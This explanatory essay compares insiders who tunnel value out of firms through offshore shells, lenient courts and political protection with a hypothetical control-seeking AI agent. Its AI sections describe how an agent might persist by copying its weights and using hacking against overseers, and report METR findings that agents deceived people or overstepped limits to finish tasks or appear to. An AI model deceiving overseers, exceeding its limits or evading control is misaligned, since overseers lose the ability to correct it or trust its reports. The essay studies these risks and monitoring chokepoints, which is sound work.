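# What insiders who expropriate firms need from havens, courts and politicians, and what a control-seeking AI agent would need instead

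## Insider expropriation, AI agents and what each needs after the taking

Insider expropriation occurs when the people who control a firm take value from it at the expense of its other owners or its creditors. It ranges from theft to legal deals that look ordinary, such as a sale at an unfair price or a salary no independent board would have approved. Economists treat it as one case of the wider problem of getting one person to act in another's interest. Since the late 1990s, they have compared how well different countries' laws limit it.

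An insider who has stripped a firm still has to keep the proceeds and stay out of prison, and depends for both on offshore bankers and lawyers, judges, and the officials who decide whom to prosecute. An AI system that tried to gain power its developers had not granted would face a roughly similar problem, though it would have little use for a bank account itself. It would need chips to run on, passwords that still worked, and some way to keep running once people noticed. The dependence matters in both cases because people can refuse to help.

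### Principals, agents and tunneling

The basic vocabulary comes from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). A principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. The agent has its own interests, so its choices will sometimes differ from those the principal would have wanted. Principals spend money on watching and restricting their agents (monitoring), agents spend money on guarantees of good conduct (bonding), and some loss remains after both. Jensen and Meckling call the total agency costs, and they find these costs wherever people cooperate, including in universities and government bureaus as well as firms.

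They had in mind a manager who runs a company for its shareholders. But in most countries, a large listed firm has a controlling shareholder, usually a founding family, and *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2002) places the main conflict between that shareholder and the firm's other investors. A shareholder can control a firm without having a claim to most of its profits. Someone who owns 55 percent of a holding company that owns 55 percent of a firm can outvote everyone at both levels, but has a claim to only about 30 percent of the firm's earnings (0.55 × 0.55).

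Tunneling is the transfer of assets or profits out of a firm to the people who control it. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) traces the word to the Czech Republic, where it described the expropriation of minority shareholders, as if assets were carried out through an underground tunnel. The paper uses the term narrowly, excluding other agency problems such as incompetence, jobs for relatives and wasteful investment. *Law and Tunneling* (Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello, 2011) widens it to cover managers who do not control the firm, so that pay above the market rate also counts. The wider usage suits a comparison with AI agents better, since an AI agent is more like a hired manager than an owner.

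In one of the two forms of tunneling, resources leave the firm. Suppose a pump maker earns 10 million dollars a year. Its founder controls the votes but owns only 30 percent of the shares, and she privately owns the foundry that supplies its castings. One year the foundry charges the pump maker 10 million dollars for castings worth 8 million. The pump maker's profit drops to 8 million, so the founder loses 600,000 dollars in dividends, but her foundry gains 2 million. She comes out 1.4 million ahead, at the expense of the other shareholders.

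In the other form, no assets leave the firm. Suppose the pump maker has a million shares worth 100 dollars each, and the founder gets the board to issue another million to her alone at 50 dollars each. The 50 million dollars she pays raises the firm's value to 150 million, but with 2 million shares, each is now worth only 75 dollars. The outsiders' stake falls from 70 million to 52.5 million. The founder gains the 17.5 million they lose, and her share of the firm rises from 30 to 65 percent. Johnson and colleagues also put forced buyouts of small shareholders and insider trading in this category.

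Atanasov and colleagues compare a firm to a grove of apple trees. An insider can steal this year's apples, steal some of the trees, or steal the title to the grove. Stealing apples and stealing trees both take resources out of the firm, but losing trees does lasting damage to what the grove can earn.

The foundry's invoices follow the pattern of a hypothetical case that four economists put to lawyers in 102 countries, described in NBER's *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* (2006). A corporate officer with large stakes in two companies arranges a sale between them at an inflated price, and complies with every rule on disclosure and approval. The economists asked how hard it would be for the minority shareholders to stop the deal or get their money back. The answers differed sharply from country to country, which is a first hint that taking the money may be easier than keeping it.

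### Taking, keeping and escaping

The insider who uses the inflated invoice to take money out of the pump maker could still lose it years later. Minority shareholders may sue, and if the firm fails, its creditors will try to recover the money. A court may issue a freezing order, which forbids a defendant to move or spend assets while the court decides a claim.

So keeping the money is a separate task with its own tools. The founder can put the foundry's earnings into a shell company, which has no real business and exists to hold assets or pass money on. She can register it in a haven, a jurisdiction whose secrecy or laws keep assets out of claimants' reach. She is still the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company, but someone now has to prove that she is.

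Insiders must also escape punishment, since money in a haven is of little use to someone in prison. For that, they need a prosecutor who never opens a case, or a minister who can stop the prosecutor from opening one. A court can protect both the money and the insider by ruling that the deal was lawful, and Johnson and colleagues describe European judges who ruled that way in tunneling cases.

*Investor protection and equity markets* (Shleifer and Wolfenzon, 2002) formally models whether an insider keeps diverted money and escapes punishment. With some probability, the authorities catch the insider, who must then return the money and pay a fine. The two penalties always occur together in the model, but in practice an insider can serve a sentence while the money stays safely abroad, or return the money and go free.

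If the model gives the two penalties separate probabilities, the insider keeps diverting money until the chance of keeping the next dollar, times outsiders' share of that dollar, equals the chance of punishment times the extra fine for taking it. A haven raises the chance of keeping the money and a political protector lowers the chance of punishment, so either can increase theft without the other.

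Shleifer and Wolfenzon also explain why legislators cannot simply set ruinous penalties. One reason is that powerful defendants who face exorbitant fines may subvert the courts, so harsher penalties make a protector more valuable to them.

### The cost-of-theft model

La Porta and colleagues give the standard way to calculate how much an insider will take. Let *a* be the insider's share of the firm (alpha in the paper), *s* the share of profit the insider diverts, and *k* the quality of shareholder protection. Diversion wastes resources because the insider has to set up intermediary companies, run legal risks and so on. The waste grows with *s*, and grows faster where *k* is high. In the simplest version, which they use for one of their predictions, the waste is *k·s*²/2 per unit of profit, and the insider bears all of it.

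Per unit of profit, then, the insider ends up with

*a*(1 − *s*) + *s* − *k·s*²/2

The first term is the insider's part of the honest dividend, the second is the diverted money, and the third is the waste. Diverting slightly more brings in 1 − *a*, since the fraction *a* of that money was coming to the insider anyway. It costs *k·s*. The insider stops where the two are equal:

*s* = (1 − *a*)/*k*

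with a cap at 1, because nobody can divert more than the whole profit.

For the pump maker, *a* is 0.3. When *k* is 3.5, the founder diverts 0.7/3.5, or 20 percent of profit, which is the 2 million dollars in the foundry's invoices. If *k* were 1, she would divert 70 percent.

| Annual profit of 10 million dollars, founder owns 30 percent | *k* = 3.5 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Founder diverts | 2.0 million | 7.0 million |
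| Waste on the way | 0.7 million | 2.45 million |
| Founder's net gain over honest dividends | 0.7 million | 2.45 million |
| Outside shareholders receive, out of 7 million | 5.6 million | 2.1 million |

(The waste equals the net gain only because of the squared term.) The formula reaches 1 at *k* = 0.7, and the founder takes everything at that value or any lower one.

The founder has less reason to steal from the firm when she owns more of it. After the cheap share issue she owns 65 percent, and with *k* at 3.5 her best diversion falls to 10 percent. The effect of ownership is weaker where protection is good. Ten extra points of ownership cut diversion by ten points when *k* is 1 and by fewer than three when *k* is 3.5.

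La Porta and colleagues tested the model on 539 large firms in 27 wealthy economies, mostly with data from 1995 and 1996. Investors valued firms more highly where the law protected shareholders better, and where the controlling shareholder owned more of the cash flow. Both results fit the model. But the test is indirect. It measures valuation because nobody can observe diversion across 539 firms, and it uses rough proxies for *k*, such as whether a country's company law has common law origins. The results give decent support for the direction of the effects, but the particular curve was chosen for convenience and the values 3.5 and 1 are illustrative.

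La Porta and colleagues had company and securities law in mind when they wrote *k*, but it can be read more broadly. If intermediary companies and legal risk make theft expensive, then a haven lowers *k* by selling the companies cheaply, and a court that accepts the insider's story or a politician who blocks the investigation lowers it by reducing the risk. This reading goes beyond the paper, but Shleifer and Wolfenzon give it some support. They note that their results hold whether better protection raises the chance of getting caught or directly raises the cost of diversion.

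On this reading, the founder's diversion could rise from 20 to 70 percent without any change in a country's company law, if the services around the theft became cheap enough. But a single number cannot show which task became easier, and a smooth curve does not describe prison very well.

### AI agents, and what "control-seeking" assumes

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue goals over many steps with little or no human oversight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an agent to turn 100,000 dollars into a million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction leaves much open, including whether the agent may use any platform, whether it can delegate work to other agents,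 and how much it must report back.

Kolt treats these as traditional principal-agent questions about who knows what, how much discretion the agent has and whom it is loyal to. He is less confident in the usual remedies, because incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which act at a speed and scale no person can follow. The founder's 30 percent stake is one such incentive, since it gives her a reason to leave some of the profit alone. An AI agent holds no shares, and it is not obvious what other incentive could replace them.

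An AI agent needs compute, model weights, credentials and persistence. Compute is the chips and running time on which a model operates. The founder keeps her money even when she is inactive, but an agent can do nothing without compute. The weights are the file of learned numbers that constitutes the model, and anyone with that file and enough compute can run it. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that make a computer system treat a request as authorised. Persistence is the agent's ability to keep running, or to resume, after its overseers try to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how an agent might persist by copying code and weights onto new hardware, or by using hacking skills to fend off people trying to regain control.

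A control-seeking AI agent is one that tries to gain or keep power its principals have not granted. This description is a hypothesis about motive that does not fit every AI agent and may fit few of them. The founder's desire for 2 million dollars needs no explanation, but an AI system's motive is disputed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes among a system's ability to undermine human control, its propensity to do so, and an environment that offers the opportunity. The propensity could come from a person who instructs the system that way, or it could arise by accident in training. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong goal. A bid for power would be a large step beyond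 this, and experts disagree about how likely anything like it is.

The most direct evidence on motive comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had access to internal ones at four leading companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts its findings into means, motive and opportunity to judge whether agents could set up a "rogue deployment", METR's term for a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. That is reassuring, but it covers only the first half of 2026 and the incidents METR could learn about.

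The two motives can be hard to tell apart. METR's examples of overreach include acquiring or using resources the agent was not meant to have. An agent might take extra compute to survive a shutdown or to speed up a slow job, and the logs could look much the same. This is a good reason to study what agents need as well as what they want. An overseer who monitors the supply of compute and credentials will see both kinds of agent without first having to determine their motives.

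### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a resource or service that an actor cannot easily do without or replace, and that somebody else can watch or cut off. Electricity does not qualify for the founder because, although she needs it, no utility company could detect her tunneling from its meter readings. Nor does the foundry's local bank account, which a tax inspector can watch but the founder can replace in an afternoon. The bank that holds the proceeds offshore is a better candidate, if few banks will take the money and somebody can compel this one to disclose information. For an AI agent that has left its developer's machines, a company that rents out chips might be a chokepoint. Such a company could run a know-your-customer check, which some providers must do to establish who a customer is before serving them.

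The usual problem is displacement, which means switching to a substitute when one route is closed. The cost-of-theft model illustrates how much this matters. Suppose regulators shut the haven that had lowered the founder's *k* to 1, and expect *k* to return to 3.5. If she has no other haven to use, her diversion falls from 70 percent of profit to 20 percent. If another haven offers nearly the same service, *k* rises only to 1.2 and her diversion falls only to 58 percent.

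## Offshore havens: moving and hiding what was taken

The foundry has overcharged the pump maker by 2 million dollars, and the money is now in the foundry's bank account. The founder's name is in the foundry's records, so a shareholder who wondered about the price of castings could easily trace the money to her. With a haven, the founder can put more companies and countries between herself and the money.

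### From the invoice to the hidden account

The insider first needs a label for the payment that an accountant will accept. An inflated invoice for castings is fairly easy to check because castings have a market price, so a fee for something without one works better. INSEAD Knowledge's *Using Tax Havens Secretly Is Bad for Shareholders* describes a common way to save tax, in which a firm moves a patent or trademark to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and the subsidiary charges the parent for using it. Shareholders keep the money and pay less tax on it if the firm owns the subsidiary, but the same invoice takes money from them if the founder owns the company that sends it.

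Suppose the foundry pays a "licence fee" of 2 million dollars to Company A in the British Virgin Islands. This distances the founder from the money, because the pump maker's books show castings, the foundry's books show a fee, and neither shows a payment to her. She needs an accountant, and perhaps an auditor, who will not ask what the licence is for.

She buys Company A from an incorporation agent, a business that forms companies for customers. A shell company costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up online, according to Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour*. At that price, shells would account for very little of the 700,000 dollars of waste in the earlier example. Most of it would have to come from legal risk and the fees of people willing to share it.

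The founder can hide her ownership of Company A by paying a nominee to appear as its owner, or by having Company B in the Seychelles own it. In the second case, a claimant who obtains Company A's records learns only Company B's name, and has to start again under Seychelles law with new lawyers.

Finally, the money has to be kept somewhere, such as in an account in Company B's name or a flat in London. A bank has to accept Company B as a customer, and under international rules both the bank and the incorporation agent should find out who the beneficial owner is. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, from EGAP, a network of political scientists, explains that only the agent is realistically placed to record the real owner. If the agent never asks for proof of identity, police who later come across the company often can't find out who owns it.

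Money moved offshore can also return to its home country. *Hide-seek-hide* (Janský, Palanská and Palanský, 2024) mentions Americans who put funds into offshore companies and then used those companies to invest in US securities, so the investor was foreign on paper.

Real structures can be much larger. The energy company Enron had 881 offshore subsidiaries when it collapsed. They reduced Enron's taxes, but according to INSEAD Knowledge, its finance chief Andrew Fastow and his friends also used offshore entities to take at least $42 million for themselves. Both uses ran through the same network, which is why outsiders find it hard to tell from a list of subsidiaries whether anyone is stealing.

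### What share prices reveal about theft

Economists have tried to separate the two uses by studying how share prices change when havens become less secretive. Bennedsen and Zeume (2018), in *Corporate Tax Havens and Transparency*, collected data on the subsidiaries of 17,331 listed firms in 52 countries. They looked at tax information exchange agreements, in which two governments promise to answer each other's requests for information in tax cases.

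These agreements don't change tax rates or tax law. If a firm uses a haven subsidiary only to save tax, an agreement should either hurt shareholders, by making aggressive schemes easier to detect, or have no effect on them. But if an insider also uses the subsidiary to steal, the agreement makes stealing riskier, so the insider takes less and more is left for everyone else. A rise in the firm's value after an agreement is therefore evidence that the insider is stealing less.

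Bennedsen and Zeume compared firms before and after their home country signed a tax information exchange agreement with a haven where they had a subsidiary, using unaffected firms as controls. The value of affected firms rose by 2.5 percent on average, and by more in weakly governed firms and those with complex haven structures. Such complexity suggests a purpose other than saving tax because, as INSEAD Knowledge notes, the patent scheme needs only one subsidiary, and adding more does not save more tax.

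In a 2015 draft, Bennedsen and Zeume also tested more ordinary explanations. Affected firms did not become clearly more profitable or less risky, and their effective tax rates did not change significantly.

The cost-of-theft model gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. When the founder diverts 20 percent of profit, shareholders get 80 percent. If their share grows by 2.5 percent, it reaches 82 percent of profit, and her diversion falls to 18 percent. This change is modest, but the average includes honest firms, and the effect could be considerably larger at firms where someone was stealing.

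The agreements were weak, so it is puzzling that investors cared about them. They provided information only on request, critics found them too complicated, and few requests succeeded. The 2015 draft offers several reasons why investors might have cared anyway: even a small extra risk of detection deters some theft, tax inspectors may pass what they learn to a firm's board, and investors may have expected automatic exchange to follow. The last reason is plausible but hard to test, and would mean that part of the 2.5 percent reflected expectations of later reforms.

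When havens signed, about a third of the firms with subsidiaries there closed them and moved entirely to havens that had not signed, which Bennedsen and Zeume call haven hopping. Firms that hopped saw no rise in value. The difference between hoppers and the rest was only borderline significant in the draft, so it is limited evidence. But it is what displacement would predict, since the other shareholders gained only where the insider did not move the subsidiary.

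The draft also reports that listed firms have more haven subsidiaries in countries with strong property rights and little corruption. Bennedsen and Zeume suggest that managers in other countries can steal without going offshore, which would make a haven partly a substitute for compliant courts and officials at home. The data are a poor test of this because they cover only subsidiaries in which the firm owns at least half. Company A would not appear, since the founder owns it herself. Russian firms in the sample have almost no haven subsidiaries, but that is weak evidence about where Russian insiders keep their money.

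### The Panama Papers

In April 2016, journalists began publishing stories based on 11.5 million documents leaked from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm. The firm had set up some 214,000 shell companies, nine in ten of them in the British Virgin Islands, Panama, the Bahamas or the Seychelles. In *The Value of Offshore Secrets*, O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume (2019) connected 338 listed firms to secret companies in the files and found that the leak reduced their combined market value by $174 billion, about $515 million per firm.

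Shareholders lost a great deal here, in apparent contradiction of the 2.5 percent rise, because they had also been making money from the leaked companies. Exposure should help them where secrecy lets insiders steal, but it can also uncover bribes that they profit from as long as nobody finds out. Saipem, an Italian energy contractor, paid 275 million dollars in bribes through Mossack Fonseca shells to win pipeline contracts worth more than 10 billion, an example from a 2016 draft of O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume's paper.

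So the fall in value is a net figure. Suppose a firm's offshore companies save it 10 million dollars a year in tax, while its founder uses them to steal 4 million a year from the other shareholders. A leak that ends both practices costs those shareholders 6 million a year. They would lose the same amount if the firm saved 6 million in tax and nobody stole anything, or if it saved 20 million and the founder stole 14 million. Expected fines for past conduct push the price down further. The 174 billion therefore doesn't measure how much insiders took, and the fall could be large even if they took a lot.

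To look for signs of theft within the total loss, O'Donovan and colleagues compared firms with each other in a 2017 draft. They found that weakly governed firms lost less, as did firms from countries where investors run a high risk of expropriation. This is what one would expect if the leak also stopped some insiders from stealing. Their summary for PRI, a network of investors, mentions one director who faced legal proceedings for using Mossack Fonseca companies to take funds.

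But the governance result can be read another way, as the authors acknowledge in the 2017 draft. Some of their measures of good governance are ties to the United States, such as a US subsidiary, and firms with those ties may have expected tougher American penalties. The authors' judgement has also shifted. In 2016 they called the economic importance of tunneling "relatively limited", but in the published abstract they list expropriation beside corruption and tax avoidance as a use of the companies. In a discussion of *The Value of Offshore Secrets*, Nielsen contrasted the value of secrecy, which the title refers to, with the market's reaction to firms caught in a leak, which the paper examines.

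Together, the two studies provide decent evidence that insiders at some listed firms use havens to steal from those firms, including in rich countries with good investor protection, but neither reliably estimates the total amount stolen.

### Agents and banks that skip the identity check

The founder needs an agent who will sell her Company A without recording who she is. In 2010 and 2011, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how hard such agents are to find. They posed as consultants from various countries and e-mailed almost 3,800 incorporation agents in more than 170 jurisdictions. They wrote that they wanted to limit liability, reduce taxes and keep the business confidential, and asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. The team repeated the exercise with more agents in 2020 and 2021.

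| Reply to each approach | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Agent wants certified identity documents | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Agent wants identity documents, uncertified | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Agent wants no identity documents | 8.7% | 10.0% |

(The published figures do not add up to exactly 100.)

In the first round, 22 percent of the agents who replied asked for no identification. Judging by the table, the share was about a quarter in the second. Findley and colleagues express the risk as the average number of agents a customer must approach before one offers an untraceable company, and this average fell from 11 to 10. They warn against reading much into such a small change, especially since the pool of agents differed, but a decade of new rules on ownership had produced no visible improvement.

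Agents in offshore centres were the strictest about identification, despite those places having the worst reputations. In the first round, a customer had to approach more than 25 agents there to find one that would offer a company without identification, compared with about 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. American agents rarely answered foreigners, but when they did, more than 40 percent of their replies offered a company without identification. Using data from 1,639 firms, Allred, Findley and colleagues also found in *Anonymous shell companies* that OECD agents were significantly less compliant than those in developing countries.

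Findley and colleagues link this to pressure from large countries, which pushed small havens to tighten their laws after 2000 but did less to tighten their own. Agents tended to be stricter in jurisdictions with stricter laws, but differences in law account for only about 17 percent of the variation in agents' behaviour. The experiment counted only replies, so it could have missed agents who asked for nothing in a first e-mail but would have wanted a passport before completing the sale.

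A company is of little use to its founder without a bank account. In the follow-up, the researchers formed 12 real shell companies and asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries to open accounts for them, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) by ICIJ, the journalists' consortium behind the Panama Papers. Some of the companies came from places known for corruption or terrorist financing, others from places like New Zealand.

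Banks have to scrutinize riskier customers more closely, but *Banking bad* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2024) reports that in practice they barely distinguished between riskier and safer ones. Signs of terrorist financing did lead to more refusals and more unanswered inquiries. Potential reward mattered about as little as risk, since it made no noticeable difference whether the company claimed 500,000 or 30 million dollars in yearly revenue. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not say that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so papers for any representative might have been enough.

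Findley and colleagues think the banks were following habits and standard procedures. If so, higher fines alone may not change much, because nobody at the bank is weighing the fine against the fee. The same weakness would matter if cloud companies had to screen the customers who rent their chips.

### How far automatic exchange has cut hidden wealth

Governments have since moved from requesting account information to exchanging it automatically. Under the Common Reporting Standard, agreed in 2014 and applied from 2016, banks identify accounts that belong to foreign residents and report balances and income to their own tax authority, which sends the information to the account holder's home country every year. The standard had 125 participating tax administrations in 2025 (Parrinello, 2026, *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*). Before such reforms, more than 90 percent of offshore financial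 wealth went unreported to tax authorities.

The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore tax evasion fell by a factor of about three over ten years. The best direct evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers used tax records to estimate that information exchange had closed about 70 percent of the offshore tax gap. Denmark has a capable tax authority, and Parrinello warns that other countries may not match it.

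People have not brought much of the money home. Offshore wealth reached an estimated 13.25 trillion dollars in 2023, about 12.5 percent of world GDP, according to Oxfam. The part that escapes tax did fall sharply at first, but since 2018 it has stayed around 2 to 4 percent of world GDP. Oxfam (2026) notes that there are no figures after 2022. Very roughly, then, between a sixth and a third of offshore wealth still goes untaxed.

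Accounts are harder to match to their owners when a company holds them. Authorities that shared statistics with the Observatory could match 82 to 96 percent of accounts in individuals' own names to a taxpayer. For accounts held through passive companies, which only hold investments, Denmark and Great Britain could match only 60 percent to their true owners. Companies and other entities held 3 percent of the reported accounts in Parrinello's sample but 48 percent of the money. About half of that money belonged to "active" businesses, whose owners the bank does not have to report. The customer declares whether a company is active or passive, so Company A could present itself as an engineering firm, although the bank is meant to check.

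Using data leaked from a bank on the Isle of Man, Bomare and Collin (2025) found in *When Bankers Become Informants* that the rules relieved the bank of reporting 81 percent of the wealth that residents of participating countries kept there. The duty passed to smaller entities, such as trust companies, and Parrinello adds that clients sometimes controlled these themselves. Foreign tax authorities received reports on only half of the 19 percent that the bank still had to report, or under a tenth of the total, though the smaller entities may have reported some of the rest. Clients at greater risk of being reported also tended to close their accounts beforehand.

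One leaky bank may not be typical. In *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy*, Boas, Collin and colleagues used official data from 26 countries and put coverage at 38 to 93 percent for the countries with the most detailed figures. They also found that data quality had improved substantially.

A more basic limitation for insider expropriation is that banks send these reports to tax authorities, and the rules largely restrict their use to tax purposes. The pump maker's minority shareholders cannot ask to see them. The founder could even declare her 2 million dollars, pay the tax and keep the rest. Exchanging the reports still puts her at some risk, since a tax inspector may ask where the money came from, but a 70 percent cut in tax evasion does not imply a similar cut in hidden loot.

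### Where the money went instead

Johannesen and Zucman, in research summarised by Janský and colleagues, found that the older agreements, under which havens shared information on request, mostly led depositors to move their money to havens that had not signed. Automatic exchange left fewer places to go and had a clearer effect. Studies in the same survey put the resulting fall in haven deposits at 14, 25 or 67 percent, partly because they measured different policies. One of them also found that deposits rose in some places outside the system, especially the United States, which has its own scheme to collect information on Americans' foreign accounts and has never joined the common standard.

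Janský and colleagues tracked assets across havens from 2011 to 2019. In their main estimate, if a country as secretive as the United Arab Emirates in 2011 had become as transparent as Luxembourg by 2019, investors would have moved about 13 percent of the portfolio assets they held there to places that stayed highly secretive. Large changes in secrecy had a disproportionately greater effect than small ones, which had little. Investors from poorer countries responded more strongly.

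Most of these assets were probably not hidden, so the 13 percent that moved may understate how strongly hidden assets responded. If only a quarter were hidden, and all the assets that moved came from that quarter, then about half of the hidden assets moved. Janský and colleagues also found that portfolio investment reacted to changes in ownership registration but not to information exchange by itself. This makes sense if a bank that does not know who its customer is has no useful information to send.

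Some owners moved their money out of havens and into other assets. Parrinello reports that about 9 percent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, some 45 billion dollars, went into British property, which the standard did not cover. Others seem to have changed their nationality on paper by buying citizenship from small countries, some of which charge as little as 100,000 dollars. A buyer's bank may then report to the new country instead of the one where the buyer lives. Haven deposits from countries that sell passports grew by about 50 percent after the sales began.

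The next extension will cover crypto-assets and real estate. As of January 2026, 76 countries had committed to exchange information on crypto-assets but only 26 on real estate, with the first exchanges due in 2028. Enforcement will matter as much as membership. One study that Parrinello cites found that strong enforcement by havens raised repatriation by up to 73 percent, while weak enforcement had no measurable effect.

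### Ownership registers in 2026

A register of beneficial owners could help the pump maker's shareholders more directly than a tax report, if they can read it and the entries are true. In 2026, the three largest efforts were moving in different directions.

The United States has largely abandoned its register of company owners. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to stop people using anonymous shell companies for crime, and companies had to start reporting their owners in January 2024. On August 11, 2026, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, permanently exempted US companies and US persons in a rule that took effect three days later. It also announced that it would delete what US persons had already reported. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that certain foreign companies that register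 to do business in the US must still report, but only their non-American owners. US agents did badly in the first shell-company experiment, and the founder could now form Company A in Delaware without reporting anything to FinCEN.

Fewer people can now use the registers in the European Union. The EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access in November 2022 on privacy grounds. A 2024 EU directive opens the registers to people who can show a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering. Parrinello writes that public access has been rolled back in many European countries. A minority shareholder who suspects wrongdoing may have to show a legitimate interest before seeing a register.

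Britain has kept its register public, but for years nobody verified the entries. Findley and colleagues found an owner named Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and another called XXXXXX. In November 2025, under a law passed in 2023, the companies registry began requiring directors and owners to prove their identity. This should keep out invented names, but it will do less about nominees, who are real people and can pass the check. Britain also registers the owners of overseas companies that hold property there, which Transparency International's *Panama Papers* (2026) counts as progress that many other major markets have yet to match.

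### Havens as protection from the state

Owning assets offshore is legal, and some owners have good reason to hide them. The Mercatus Center's *Offshore Banking Guards against Tyranny* gives the example of Saudi Arabia, where the government detained many of the country's richest people in Riyadh hotels in 2017 and reportedly demanded up to 70 percent of their wealth. One prince went free after agreeing to pay a billion dollars. Money in a foreign account was harder for the government to seize.

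The United Arab Emirates, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Argentina had the most offshore wealth relative to GDP in 2007, according to estimates. Owners in most of these countries had some cause to fear confiscation. But according to the Mercatus Center piece, Belgium, Britain, Germany and France also ranked fairly high, and tax is a likelier motive there.

This defence is reasonable, and it complicates any plan to end secrecy altogether. A bank that refuses to tell a predatory government about an account will usually refuse the pump maker's shareholders too, and it may have no good way to judge whose claim is better. Automatic exchange has the opposite problem, because it sends account details to the government of the country where the owner lives, even if that government is predatory.

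However, fear of predation does not seem to explain most new offshore companies. *Expropriations, Property Confiscations and New Offshore Entities* (2018) uses the Panama Papers to study what happens when governments confiscate property. Its evidence links new offshore companies mainly to reasonably well-run governments that had become more serious about seizing the proceeds of crime.

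## Courts that accept the insider's version

The founder's 2 million dollars may now belong to a Seychelles company on paper, but the invoices, the witnesses, the founder and the judges are all still in her home country. If the judges decide that the pump maker simply paid a high price for castings, the other shareholders lose their claim to the money and she has much less need of the Seychelles.

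A court is captured if its judge accepts the insider's version because she bribed him or because her friends control his next promotion. But an honest judge could also accept it if the law only requires him to ask whether the pump maker had a business reason to buy castings.

An insider usually gains more from an honest ruling under a lenient law than from a bribed one. A bribe works on one judge, so she may have to pay again on appeal, and a foreign court can refuse to honour a bought judgment. An honest ruling is more likely to survive an appeal, because the higher judges apply the same lenient law, and foreign judges have little reason to distrust it. A corrupt judge can also be prosecuted, while a lenient law goes on protecting other insiders until legislators or a higher court change it.

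### Care, loyalty and the plausible business purpose

Johnson and colleagues explain that judges in all major legal systems assess directors by two duties, care and loyalty. The duty of care requires a director to act as a reasonable and prudent person would. Judges usually apply it through the business judgment rule, which gives directors without a conflict of interest the benefit of the doubt unless the other side proves negligence or wilful harm. This makes sense for ordinary decisions, since a judge who reviews a failed factory years later knows things the board could not have known. The duty of loyalty covers conflicts of interest, forbidding insiders to profit at the shareholders' expense and letting a judge ask whether a deal was fair.

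The founder would probably win under a lenient version of the duty of care and lose under the duty of loyalty as British and American judges apply it. Under the lenient duty of care, the shareholders must show that the purchase had no legitimate business purpose and that she only wanted to enrich herself. They can't, because a pump maker needs castings. Under the duty of loyalty, her ownership of the foundry makes the deal suspect. She would need something like an independent valuation to show that a stranger would have charged about the same, but she paid 25 percent above the market price.

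In common law countries like Britain and the United States, judges develop broad principles such as fairness case by case. Civil law countries like France and Italy rely more on written rules, which make the law predictable but allow an insider to design an unfair deal that complies with all of them. Adding a duty of loyalty to the statute book may not be enough. American drafters put one into Japanese company law after the Second World War, but Japanese judges avoided analyzing conflicts of interest closely and kept to a more formal approach.

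### Three cases the insiders won

In France, the Peronnet family controlled a company, SARL Peronnet, that needed a warehouse. Family members set up a second company that they alone owned. It bought land, borrowed money to build the warehouse, leased the building to SARL Peronnet and repaid the loan out of the rent. SAICO, a minority shareholder in SARL Peronnet, sued, arguing that SARL Peronnet could have built the warehouse itself, in which case SAICO would have owned part of it.

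The court ruled for the family. It reasoned that the lease was not against the company's interest, because SARL Peronnet's sales had grown, and that the family had not acted solely for its own benefit, because SAICO had gained from the growth too. French law required nothing more. The judges compared SAICO's position with what it had been before the warehouse was built, and did not ask whether the rent was fair. SAICO's own comparison was with the position it would have had if the company had built the warehouse for itself. Most legal tunneling looks harmless by the judges' comparison, because a firm can grow while an insider takes part of the growth.

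In the Italian case, a Swiss firm called Sarcem owned 51 percent of Marcilli, a machinery maker, and two individuals owned the rest. The two complained that Sarcem forced Marcilli to export only through Sarcem, took too large a markup, overcharged for trade fairs and paid late. Sarcem had a clear motive, since 49 of every 100 francs it moved out of Marcilli came from the minority. Minority shareholders in Italy could not seek damages without Sarcem's consent, so the two asked the court to investigate.

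The judges declined to appoint an investigator. They found that Sarcem's influence was consistent with a group-wide policy, and that Marcilli's president, who also ran Sarcem, owed his duty to the group. Italy's conflict-of-interest rules covered only formal decisions by the board or the shareholders, not everyday sales like these. Without an investigator, the minority shareholders had little hope of establishing how much the markup had cost them.

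The minority shareholders of Barro, a Belgian company, accused its French parent, Flambo, of trying to pledge Barro as security for Flambo's debts and of making Barro buy Flambo's new shares. They also alleged that Flambo withdrew a large sum without repaying it and took over a contract Barro had with Rank Xerox. The court ruled that a subsidiary may support its parent as long as the subsidiary is in no danger of bankruptcy. It barred further transfers without judicial review, but did not make Flambo return anything or change Barro's board.

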